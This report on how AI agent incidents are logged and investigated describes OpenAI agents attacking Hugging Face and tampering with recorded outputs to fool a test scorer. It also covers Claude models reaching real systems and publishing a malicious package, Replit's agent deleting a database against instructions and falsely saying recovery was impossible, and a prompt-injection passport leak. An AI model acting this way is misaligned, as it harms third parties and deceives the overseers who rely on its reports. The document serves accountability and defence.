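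The order of events was harder to establish. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. This accuracy is enough to reconstruct a four-day attack, but might not be enough to match an action to one of several requests that reached a service within the same minute.

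In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also made a recorded command or its output differ from what had really happened. The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, but could not rule out subtler ones. In its own report, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that METR found in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

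The reviewers also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The reviewers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

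The review's scope is its biggest limitation for anyone trying to find every third party that the agents dealt with. The reviewers looked for other organisations that the agents had attacked on the way to Hugging Face and found no major ones apart from OpenAI itself, though they read that part of the analysis quickly. The review didn't cover attacks unrelated to Hugging Face or anything after 13 July, so it can't rule out other victims.

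### The dispute over releasing the traces

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack to others in the industry. A day before Delangue described these requests publicly, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives had made similar demands, including for an explanation of how the agent had justified its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date.

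OpenAI published that report on 26 August, together with a shorter account that quotes some of the agents' messages and reasoning. METR published its findings the same day. Its private report to OpenAI had included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others.

Readers got a detailed account, and the independent reviewers had access to far more evidence than they could publish. This is much better than relying on OpenAI alone, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis or search the transcripts for mentions of their own systems. The transcripts contain stolen credentials and working attacks, which is a good reason not to publish them in full. It is a weaker reason not to give an affected company the parts that concern it.

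Anthropic published one complete, lightly redacted transcript from the most worrying of its incidents. It held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review started on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In four of these runs, the models had attacked the same organisation, so the six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April.

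On 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, the model had published a malicious software package without choosing a victim. The package ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that routinely installs and checks new packages. The public package registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. That protected other users, but nobody seems to have traced the package to Anthropic until Anthropic searched its transcripts.

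Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents do much of the looking, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for an independent review by METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

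Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, this time including training runs, the logs of sub-agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Its main value was as a check for other incidents, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that Anthropic needed the search to find the original four.

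How reassuring is it that the search found no more? Finding the four known incidents again is a good sign, but four is a small number from which to estimate how many others it missed. The search could have failed in several ways:

- The first filter might pass over a run that reached the internet through an internal server, if no outside address appeared in the transcript.
- Claude might read a harmful action as part of a simulated exercise. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads models' reasoning, the software missed the malicious package for this reason. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor believed it.
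- Less serious incidents may remain, because Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases at least as severe as the four.
- Anthropic can search only the transcripts it has. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own tests, and that case was not one of the four.

Anthropic kept the transcripts from January and April, but nobody searched them thoroughly enough until July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts after the evaluations. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the one from January would have been gone before anyone searched for it.

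METR's review of these incidents was to last at least eight weeks. Unlike in the OpenAI case, its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so METR can look for others.

### Which findings needed which records

Anthropic's four incidents were discovered through records on the agents' side. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had records of their own systems but had no reason to examine them until then.

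Transcripts were also necessary to understand what the agents were trying to do. From the logs it recovered, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had a way to produce the right answer, but they believed the scorer would reject it if they had obtained it by cheating. The sandbox command logs would look much the same under either explanation.

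Reasoning traces can mislead too. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation as too strong. In the case of the malicious package, Anthropic showed what the model had seen, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly wrote this in only about 1% of its steps. The transcripts were better evidence of what the model contacted than of what it believed.

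Hugging Face's records were the best evidence of what had happened inside its systems. The company could check that its published software was intact and determine that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. A transcript might show that an agent downloaded a file, but not whether anything else on the server had changed. METR had 1,300 transcripts but still relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion.

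The companies needed both sides' records to connect the intrusion to OpenAI. OpenAI had transcripts in which its agents discussed attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had records of thousands of the agents' actions. Neither company recognised the other's part in the incident until they compared credentials on 20 July.

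## What a log should record about each interaction

METR had to estimate when OpenAI's agents acted because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. Adding a time to every entry takes almost no effort, but nobody can do it afterwards. The deployer therefore has to decide what to record before it knows what an investigator will need.

An investigator will probably ask who acted, on whose behalf, with what authority, toward whom and when, as well as what the agent sent, what it received in response and what changed as a result.

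### An example entry

The table shows what a log could record to answer these questions about the passport upload in the invented travel firm case, where an agent followed instructions on a hotel review page and sent a client's passport to a stranger's form. The table includes only part of each fingerprint.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Run R-58, entry 5 | Identifies the entry; a jump in the numbers suggests a gap |
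| Recorder | Scaffold | Shows which software wrote the entry |
| Agent | travel-assistant, version 3.4 | Shows who acted, and whether an update came shortly before |
| Model | Name and version from the provider | Lets someone rerun the step with the same model |
| User | Employee 204; link to the instruction | Shows for whom the agent was working |
| Parent agent | None | Names the agent that launched this one, if any |
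| Permission | May submit web forms | Shows which rule allowed the action |
| Approval | None requested | Shows whether a person agreed to this particular upload |
| Credential | None; anyone can use the form | Identifies the account, or the key by its fingerprint |
| Tool and action | Browser, version 12.1: submit form | Shows what the agent asked the tool to do |
| Destination | Full address of the form; form host's network address | Leads to the third party |
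| Source of destination | Entry 2, review page | Shows where the address first appeared in the run |
| Time sent | 2 March 2026, 10:16:31.204 UTC | Places the upload in the order of events |
| Time of reply | 10:16:33.118 UTC | Helps to compare the agent's clock with the form host's |
| Data sent | Passport scan from entry 3; 412,806 bytes; fingerprint 7c1e…90b4; link to a copy | Shows what left the firm |
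| Reply | "Received"; fingerprint a05d…3f27; link to a copy | Shows what the agent got back |
| Service's number | K-5521 | Matches the form host's own entry |
| Outcome | Completed, no error | Separates completed actions from failed or refused ones |
| Change | New file at the form host, according to its reply | Shows what the action altered, and how anyone knows |
| Reasoning | Link to stored text | May help to explain why the agent did it |

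A log should record permission and approval in separate fields. The firm had allowed the agent to submit web forms, so the upload broke no rule, but nobody looked at this form. An investigator who saw only the word "authorised" might conclude that the employee had agreed to the upload.

The scaffold can record where the form's address came from by searching for it in everything the model has received so far. This search gives a good clue but can fail, because the model may have guessed the address or assembled it from parts.

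No field names the form's owner, because the agent never learned who that was.

### Information that helps to explain the cause

Ezell and colleagues chose their fields by working back from the possible causes of an incident, an approach they took from accident investigation in aviation and similar industries. They divide the causes into system factors (problems in how developers trained or built the agent), contextual factors (the conditions of the particular task) and cognitive errors (visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). They use the word "cognitive" without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

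The passport upload may have involved all of these. The scaffold did not filter the review page, the page contained a harmful instruction, and the agent treated that instruction as part of its job. The paper's table links each kind of information to the causes it can help to identify:

| Information | Causes |
|---|---|
| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions), logs of scaffold components, system documentation, change logs, scaffold code and other system files | System |
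| User prompts, outside material such as web pages, all information about tools | Contextual |
| Reasoning traces, the model's replies and actions, timestamps and identifiers, model settings, access to the model itself | System, contextual and cognitive |

No entry in the table points only to cognitive errors. An investigator who suspects the agent misunderstood the review page has to use records that could equally reveal a badly built scaffold. The table also rests on the authors' judgement. They used only public information for their worked example, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they could not check the table against a full log.

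For each tool that an agent used, the paper recommends that developers and deployers keep:

- what the agent did or tried to do with the tool, and what it was probably trying to achieve;
- what information the tool returned;
- what instructions the agent had for using the tool, and how it received them;
- how it gained access, whether without a login, with the user's or developer's credentials, or through an account it created itself;
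- what the tool could use for personalisation, such as the user's location or history;
- the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart;
- any errors and their causes, such as a paywall, a bot detector or an error code.

A log should record any accounts the agent creates, because users can't list accounts they were never told about. It should also record personalisation, because a website may show the agent a page that the investigator will never see. The tool's state is harder to record. A deployer that runs its own browser can save the shopping cart, but an agent changing a hotel reservation would have to request the reservation before and after the change to learn the state of the hotel's booking system.

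### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and colleagues say they ask for more than Ezell and colleagues do because they were concerned with attacks on agents. They want logs to record reads and writes to memory, to detect tampering; delegation and trust boundaries, to find where a breach began; and messages between agents, to catch problems that arise only when agents interact.

A log should record each write to the agent's memory, with its source, because the cause of a harm may occur in an earlier run than the harm itself. Suppose the review page had contained an instruction to remember that this hotel group collects passports through the form, and the agent uploaded the scan two weeks later. The later run's log would show that the form's address came from the agent's memory, but not how it got there. The record of the memory write would identify the review page as the source. The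 paper recommends recording the version of any memory or data source the agent used, or a full copy if it has no version number or the agent can change it.

The delegation record should cover the whole chain, starting with the person or agent who began the task, and show whether each tool call used the user's permissions or the agent's own. A trust boundary separates parts of a system with different levels of trust. The travel firm, for example, might trust its employees' instructions but not text from web pages. If its records document that boundary, an investigator can see that the passport request came from the untrusted side.

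The experts also distinguish the autonomy that an agent's design allows from the autonomy it had during the incident. For example, the firm's agent might be able to work without supervision, but an employee had chosen to approve each upload. They likewise distinguish the tools available to an agent from the ones it used.

When an agent operates a browser, the log may contain only clicks at points on the screen. The paper recommends translating these clicks into meaningful actions, such as "clicked the approve button", but doing this reliably is still an open research problem.

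Both papers recommend logging reasoning traces, outside material and details of tool use. They differ mainly because Ezell and colleagues want to explain why an agent failed, while Pustozerova and colleagues also want to find out how an attacker got in. The later paper's table has rows for memory, identity and trust boundaries, but none for the state of a tool before and after use. An investigator looking for an unknown third party needs both sets of fields, because at first it may be unclear whether there was an attack. The passport form, for example, could belong to a thief or to a careless hotel whose files later leaked.

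To protect confidentiality, Ezell and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details from the logs that accompany an incident report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to publish a report containing its secrets. They would therefore prefer standard reports to use broad categories instead of free text, with a fuller record available for reproducing the incident or for a court.

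The list is a reasonable starting point, but it is expert opinion. Two editors compiled it from contributions by experts, who wrote about their own areas and did not necessarily endorse the rest. Neither paper tests which log fields investigators use in practice.

### Full content or only a fingerprint

The hardest choice is whether to keep what the agent sent and received or only a fingerprint of it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and replaces them with fingerprints. This protects the client if someone steals the log, and it saves space. The drawback, according to the monitoring company OpenObserve, is that finding out why a model gave a bad answer usually requires reading the prompt and reply, which are also the most sensitive data.

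A fingerprint is enough if somebody still has the original. The travel firm has the passport scan, so it can compute the scan's fingerprint again and confirm that the agent sent that file. But if the review page's author has since removed the instruction and nobody kept a copy, the fingerprint proves that the page has changed but not what it used to contain. An investigator also can't search fingerprints for a word or a receipt number, and the fingerprint of the form host's copy won't match if the host compressed the image on arrival.

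Fingerprints also don't protect the privacy of all content. Sharif's draft states that nobody can recover the original content from a fingerprint. That is true in practice for a scan, but a computer could try every nine-digit passport number in minutes and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, but the result would no longer match an ordinary fingerprint from the form host.

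The draft allows a deployer to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by entry number. This seems the best arrangement for most deployers because staff can search the log without seeing raw data such as copies of passports, and the deployer can delete that data earlier than the log.

### What storage would cost

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a run makes 200 tool calls and the log keeps 20 kB for each, or 4 MB per run. Keeping only 1 kB of metadata and fingerprints per call would reduce this to 0.2 MB. A deployer with a million runs a day would store 4 TB a day in the first case and 0.2 TB in the second. Over 180 days, the totals would be 720 TB and 36 TB.

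The 1 kB figure is plausible but low. Sharif estimates 500 to 2,000 bytes per entry and uses separate entries for a call and its response. The 20 kB figure could be far too low for an agent that handles images, since the passport scan alone is about twice the size of the whole run's metadata. However, Sharif expects compression to shrink archived logs to between a tenth and a fifth of their original size.

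The estimate also assumes that the log stores each piece of text only once. Scaffolds such as Codex resend the conversation with every request. If each call added 20 kB and the log kept every input in full, the inputs would come to 20 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 402 MB, compared with 4 MB if the log stored only the additions. A log that stores only the additions must also record when the scaffold shortens or drops earlier text, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what the model received.

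### Reasoning traces

As in the passport case, an investigator usually doesn't need reasoning traces to establish that an agent contacted a third party or online service. Leaving the traces out of the log also saves space and avoids recording the model's remarks about clients.

Traces become more useful when the investigator asks why the agent acted. The travel agent might have written that the hotel required a passport, or that the employee had asked for one, and each would suggest a different fault. Pustozerova and colleagues want deployers to save all of this text. A trace may not reflect what caused the model to act, so it can support an explanation but rarely proves it.

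Sharif's draft includes only an optional fingerprint of the reasoning. The fingerprint can show that a reasoning trace presented later is the original, but only if someone kept the trace.

### Failed and refused attempts

A log of only successful actions would be shorter and easier to read. It would leave out retries of a broken website, which can number in the hundreds, and blocked requests, which a careless reader might mistake for visits.

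An action that the agent records as failed may still have reached the third party. If the connection had dropped after the form host stored the passport scan, the agent would have recorded a timeout even though the form's owner had the scan. Records of refused attempts are also useful as warnings. If the firm's software had blocked an upload to the same form the week before, that entry could have exposed the review page before the agent uploaded any client's passport scan.

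Recording every attempt and its outcome clearly is worth the extra entries. Sharif's draft defines five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated (passed to a person or a higher authority). It also has codes for why an attempt was denied, such as a missing permission.

The draft requires some entries to be written before an action takes place. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, this applies to any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work. If the scaffold crashes during an upload, the earlier entry may be the only record of the upload. But "success" in such an entry means only that the agent had permission to proceed, which could easily mislead an investigator. The draft's own example is confusing because an entry supposedly written before a sanctions check already gives the check's duration, 145 milliseconds.

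### Sampling and levels of detail

A sample of runs is enough to estimate how often agents make payments or visit hotel sites, and it exposes fewer people's data, but it works badly for tracing a particular contact. If the travel firm kept a random 10% of its runs, it would have a 10% chance of keeping the run with the passport. If it kept a random 10% of entries instead, the chance of keeping all three entries for the review page, the opening of the scan and the upload would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

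A deployer could keep metadata for every action and full content only for selected runs, but choosing those runs is difficult. A rule that kept content only for failed runs would have discarded the content of the passport run, which ended without an error and with a polite email to the client. That content would have been saved if the rule had been to keep it whenever an agent sent a file to a new destination.

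Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Their examples are agents that can help with financial decisions, make purchases through a user's accounts or view material about weapons. This concentrates storage on the agents that seem most dangerous, but it relies on predicting the danger, and an agent that few people would consider high-risk, such as a hotel-booking assistant, could still cause harm.

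Setting the level of detail by type of action may work better. A deployer could keep full content and approvals for payments, delegation and outgoing files, and mostly metadata for routine searches. Such rules are more complicated to maintain. They should still require keeping copies of the web pages an agent reads, even if only for a few weeks.

### Existing formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring data common names so different companies' software can read it. Its conventions for generative AI describe an agent's work as a series of operations, such as calling a model or running a tool. The conventions are changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry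 GenAI Conventions*, reports that they were still marked "Development" in August and that the new repository had no official release.

Sharif's draft has 12 mandatory fields. It is one person's proposal, which the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 19 February 2027. The table compares the draft with OpenTelemetry, using the agent fields that the monitoring company Axiom lists for OpenTelemetry.

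| Question | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent's number and name, when available | Agent's identifier and version |
| For whom? | Conversation number, when available | Session number; no field for the user |
| With what authority? | Not among the agent fields | Level of identity checking; optionally the login method and the policy applied |
| Toward whom? | Tool name | Tool name; optionally the tool server's address |
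| When? | Start and end of each operation | Time of each entry; optionally the duration |
| What did it send? | Tool-call details; sensitive content usually off by default | Fingerprint |
| What came back? | As above | Fingerprint; optionally the size |
| What changed? | Whether the operation failed | One of five outcomes |

Both formats would need additions to cover the passport case. Sharif's draft records parameters only as a fingerprint, and the form's address would be one of the browser's parameters. The travel firm could therefore follow the draft exactly and still have a log that showed only that the agent had used its browser. OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for web requests can supply the address if the developer turns them on. A deployer using either format should add fields for the user, the full destination and any number the service returned.

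ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing a more general standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Members voted on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). It covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, but the public summaries don't list its fields. A related European logging standard, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, and BSI made a draft of it available in May (*BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

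Deployers should check any claim that a product or format already meets these standards. For example, Sharif's draft includes a mapping to ISO/IEC 24970 but describes it as a standard on AI life cycle processes, which are covered by a different standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023).

### What deployed agents actually record

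Nobody seems to have published a survey of what deployed agents log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers what companies document about their agents and what users can see, which may differ from what the companies store.

The closest evidence comes from a single open-source agent framework, ZeroClaw. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined its roughly 136,000 lines of source code and found no structured record of the agent's actions. ZeroClaw has a shared component for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypass it and write their own log messages. That proportion stayed at about a third over four versions, while the number of files more than doubled.

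Yu recommends automatically attaching the same logging code to every function that calls a tool or a model, so that programmers don't have to write it each time. The study promotes this method and covers only one framework, so other agents may have better logs. In ZeroClaw, though, a better log format would not be enough, because much of the code would still bypass it.

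## Missing entries and altered logs

An investigator who searched only the events that ZeroClaw's shared component reported might find no trace of a third party the agent had dealt with. How much an empty search proves depends largely on coverage, the probability that an interaction was logged.

### Why entries go missing

Suppose the travel firm in the invented case searches its agent's log for the passport form and finds nothing. An agent could still have sent the client's scan to a stranger:

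- An employee may have used a personal agent on a laptop, which kept its transcripts there.
- The agent may have worked in the employee's own browser and logged only clicks and screenshots, without the form's address.
- A sub-agent may have made the upload and returned only "formalities complete".
- The booking service may have received the scan and passed it to a contractor. The agent's log would end at the booking service, because the rest happened on that company's computers.
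- The firm may have kept only a sample of runs, or the model provider may have agreed to store nothing.
- Someone may have deleted the entry, either to hide it or on schedule. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months of storage may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

Long runs can also lose details through compaction. When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in, the scaffold replaces earlier parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of ways to audit agents, lists dropped identifiers among the risks of compaction. If the firm saved only the shortened conversation, the receipt number K-5521 might be gone. The review recommends recording which identifiers each compaction kept or dropped, with a link to the full transcript and its hash.

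A separate monitoring program can fill some gaps in the logs, but it can also miss activity. A monitor attached to a single process can miss other programs that the agent launches, as well as programs in containers, which the Docker software starts separately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* used such a monitor to watch agents and had to extend it to cover both.

Good logging software can make some gaps visible. Sharif's draft format requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry about the gap, and recommends a closing entry with the number of entries in the session. If an agent splits into parallel branches, each branch gets its own log, and the parent's log must name it. An investigator can then notice that an ending or a whole branch is missing, but these measures don't reveal actions that the logging software never detected.

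### Asking the agent

An agent's own account of what it did may be an unreliable way to fill a gap in the log, because the model answers from the text it currently has. If a sub-agent contacted the third party, or the scaffold dropped the relevant text, the model may have no information about the contact and still give a confident answer.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had ruled out a rollback to an earlier state and had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The rollback then worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, said the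 company had backups.

Some news reports repeated the agent's mistaken claim as fact. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's own logs confirmed an irreversible deletion, apparently referring to messages in Lemkin's screenshots. A log of those messages would prove that the agent made the claim, but someone had to check the backups or try the rollback to find out whether it was true.

These accounts don't show why the agent was wrong. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The agent was right about the deletion itself, which Masad confirmed. Its statement that it had "panicked" is much harder to check. Investigators can use an agent's account to decide where to look, but they need another record to confirm it.

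### What an empty search proves

Let *p* be the probability that contact occurred, estimated from other evidence before the search. Let *c* be the log's coverage and *s* the probability that the search finds an entry in the log. Assume for now that the search never returns a false match.

If contact took place, the search finds it with probability *cs* and misses it with probability 1 − *cs*. There are therefore two ways to find nothing. Either contact took place and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *cs*), or there was no contact, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pcs*, so the probability of contact after an empty search is:

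*p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*)

Suppose the travel firm puts the chance that its agent contacted the form host at 30%, and its search finds 95% of logged entries. If the log holds 90% of the agent's activity, an empty search lowers that chance to about 6%. If the log holds half, the chance falls only to about 18%, and even a perfect search would leave it at about 18% because it can't find missing entries. The first set of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR held roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and with a log that incomplete, the chance would fall only to about 23%.

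The firm can estimate coverage by comparing the agent's log with an independent record. For example, if its network gateway recorded 200 of the agent's connections and 184 of them also appear in the agent's log, coverage is about 0.92 for traffic that crosses the gateway. METR checked OpenAI's transcripts against the message board in a similar way.

A log's average coverage can be misleading, since the log may include nearly every payment but only half of the page views. Coverage may also be lowest for the contacts that matter most, because someone who attacks an agent has a reason to remove the evidence.

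A tired investigator could easily overlook a relevant entry among many false matches, which lowers *s*. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching a log with a separate field for safety checks returned only the right entry.

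### Searching millions of transcripts

When a company searches its whole archive, it usually wants to know how many incidents it has missed. If it expected *m* incidents before the search and had the same chance of finding each one, it should expect to miss *m*(1 − *cs*), where *c* is coverage. With five expected incidents and the same *s* as before, it should expect to miss about 0.7 incidents at a coverage of 0.9 and 2.6 at 0.5.

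This formula doesn't include the number of transcripts. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is more reassuring than the search of 141,006 only if the additional transcripts raised coverage. They may well have, since the smaller search missed the January incident.

The value of *s* is harder to determine. Anthropic's search had two stages, a filter and a review by Claude. If each stage catches 95% of incidents and their errors are independent, together they catch about 90%. A search that catches 80% of incidents would still find all four known ones 41% of the time, and one that catches half would do so 6% of the time. Planting a few hundred realistic test incidents in the archive would give a much better estimate.

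At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have to check about 920 false alarms. They might dismiss a real incident by mistake, which would lower *s* further.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Entries can also disappear or change after the software has written them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most OpenClaw-type agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who could only send the agent messages tampered with the log files of three of the four agents, including one designed for security.

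The simplest defence is to send each entry immediately to storage where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Linux, for example, can mark a file as append-only. An agent with ordinary permissions then cannot alter earlier entries, but an administrator can remove the mark, so the mark gives an outsider little reason to trust the log.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998) explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one can protect its log by sending every entry there. Without such a connection, they write, cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but can't prevent it. Prevention requires hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer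 for this purpose.

A log's reliability also depends on which software writes the entries. Sharif's draft lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of its five trust levels. At higher levels, it recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, that signs entries with its own key. The deployer often runs the gateway too and may have a strong incentive to omit or alter records, so the draft is too optimistic when it argues that a separate component has no such incentive.

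### Hash chains

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. The software computes an entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. The table shows a short chain for the passport case, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

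| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched review page | GENESIS | 4b1e |
| 2 | Uploaded passport scan | 4b1e | c07a |
| 3 | Emailed client | c07a | 91d3 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "Uploaded dinner menu". The new text gives the hash 5f68, so anyone who recalculates the hash will see that it doesn't match the recorded c07a. The employee can replace c07a with 5f68 in entry 2, but entry 3 still contains c07a. Replacing it there too changes the hash of entry 3 from 91d3 to 2ae9. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who noted 91d3 beforehand can tell that it has changed.

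Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed those at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against.

A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed or reordered the entries before a hash that the investigator trusts. If the scaffold had wrongly written "Uploaded dinner menu" in the first place, the chain would preserve the error. It also can't restore an entry that the software never wrote, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no break in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

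They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, so that outsiders could check that nobody had modified the recorder. They haven't built this design. It would make the recorder harder to bypass, but bypassing it might still be possible.

Hash chains add little time or storage. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured 22.42 microseconds to record an entry in a chain, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to a plain list in memory. That is 93 times as long, but a thousand entries would still take only about 0.02 seconds, which is less than many single model calls take. The recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry in its full version, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. At 512 bytes each, a thousand entries take up about half a megabyte. Checking content before an action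 takes far longer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a median of 8.3 milliseconds for one scanner that does this.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an investigator has to recalculate every hash from there to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left.

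In a log of four entries, the owner can prove that entry 3 is included by supplying the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the hash of entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

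Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted Merkle trees for logs whose owner may be dishonest. For a log of 80 million events, their software could prove that the log contained a given event using 3 kB of data, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The software can also prove that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Without this second proof, an owner could change or delete past events and publish a new tree that is still valid.

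A tamper-evident log works only if somebody checks it. An owner who knows that nobody will ask for proof of an entry can change it without being caught. The travel firm's client, for example, would have to obtain the root hash and ask for proofs, or rely on an auditor to do so.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the web. A certificate vouches for a website's identity, and a wrongly issued one lets an impostor pose as the site. Issuers submit their certificates to public logs so that website owners can find any they didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) define the proofs for these logs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. To address this problem, Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the root hashes they have received,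 or that the log's owner publish the root hash where everyone sees the same one.

An ordinary Merkle proof also doesn't show that a search result is complete. If an investigator asks for every entry about the form host, the owner could supply three with valid proofs and hold back a fourth. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to add labels to the tree so that the owner can prove no matching entry is missing. The form host would have to be among the labels, and the proof would still cover only logged actions.

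### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects old entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine. The logging machine uses the key to compute the first entry's authentication code, which nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to make a new one, permanently erases the old one, and repeats this for every entry.

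A hash can't be run backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 can find the key for entry 501 but not the earlier keys. The intruder can delete the first 500 entries but can't write convincing replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the loss when it next receives the log. The method also derives each entry's encryption key from its secret key, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

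From entry 501 onward, the intruder can write anything. For an AI agent, the method can therefore protect the record of how an attack began, if the machine wrote that record before the intruder took control. The method does not protect against a deployer that runs both machines, because the trusted machine has the first key and can compute all the others from it.

### Outside witnesses

A deployer that holds every copy of a log can rewrite the log and recompute the hashes. It can make such changes detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If the travel firm had sent 91d3 to its client on Monday, it couldn't have produced the dinner-menu version on Friday without the client noticing.

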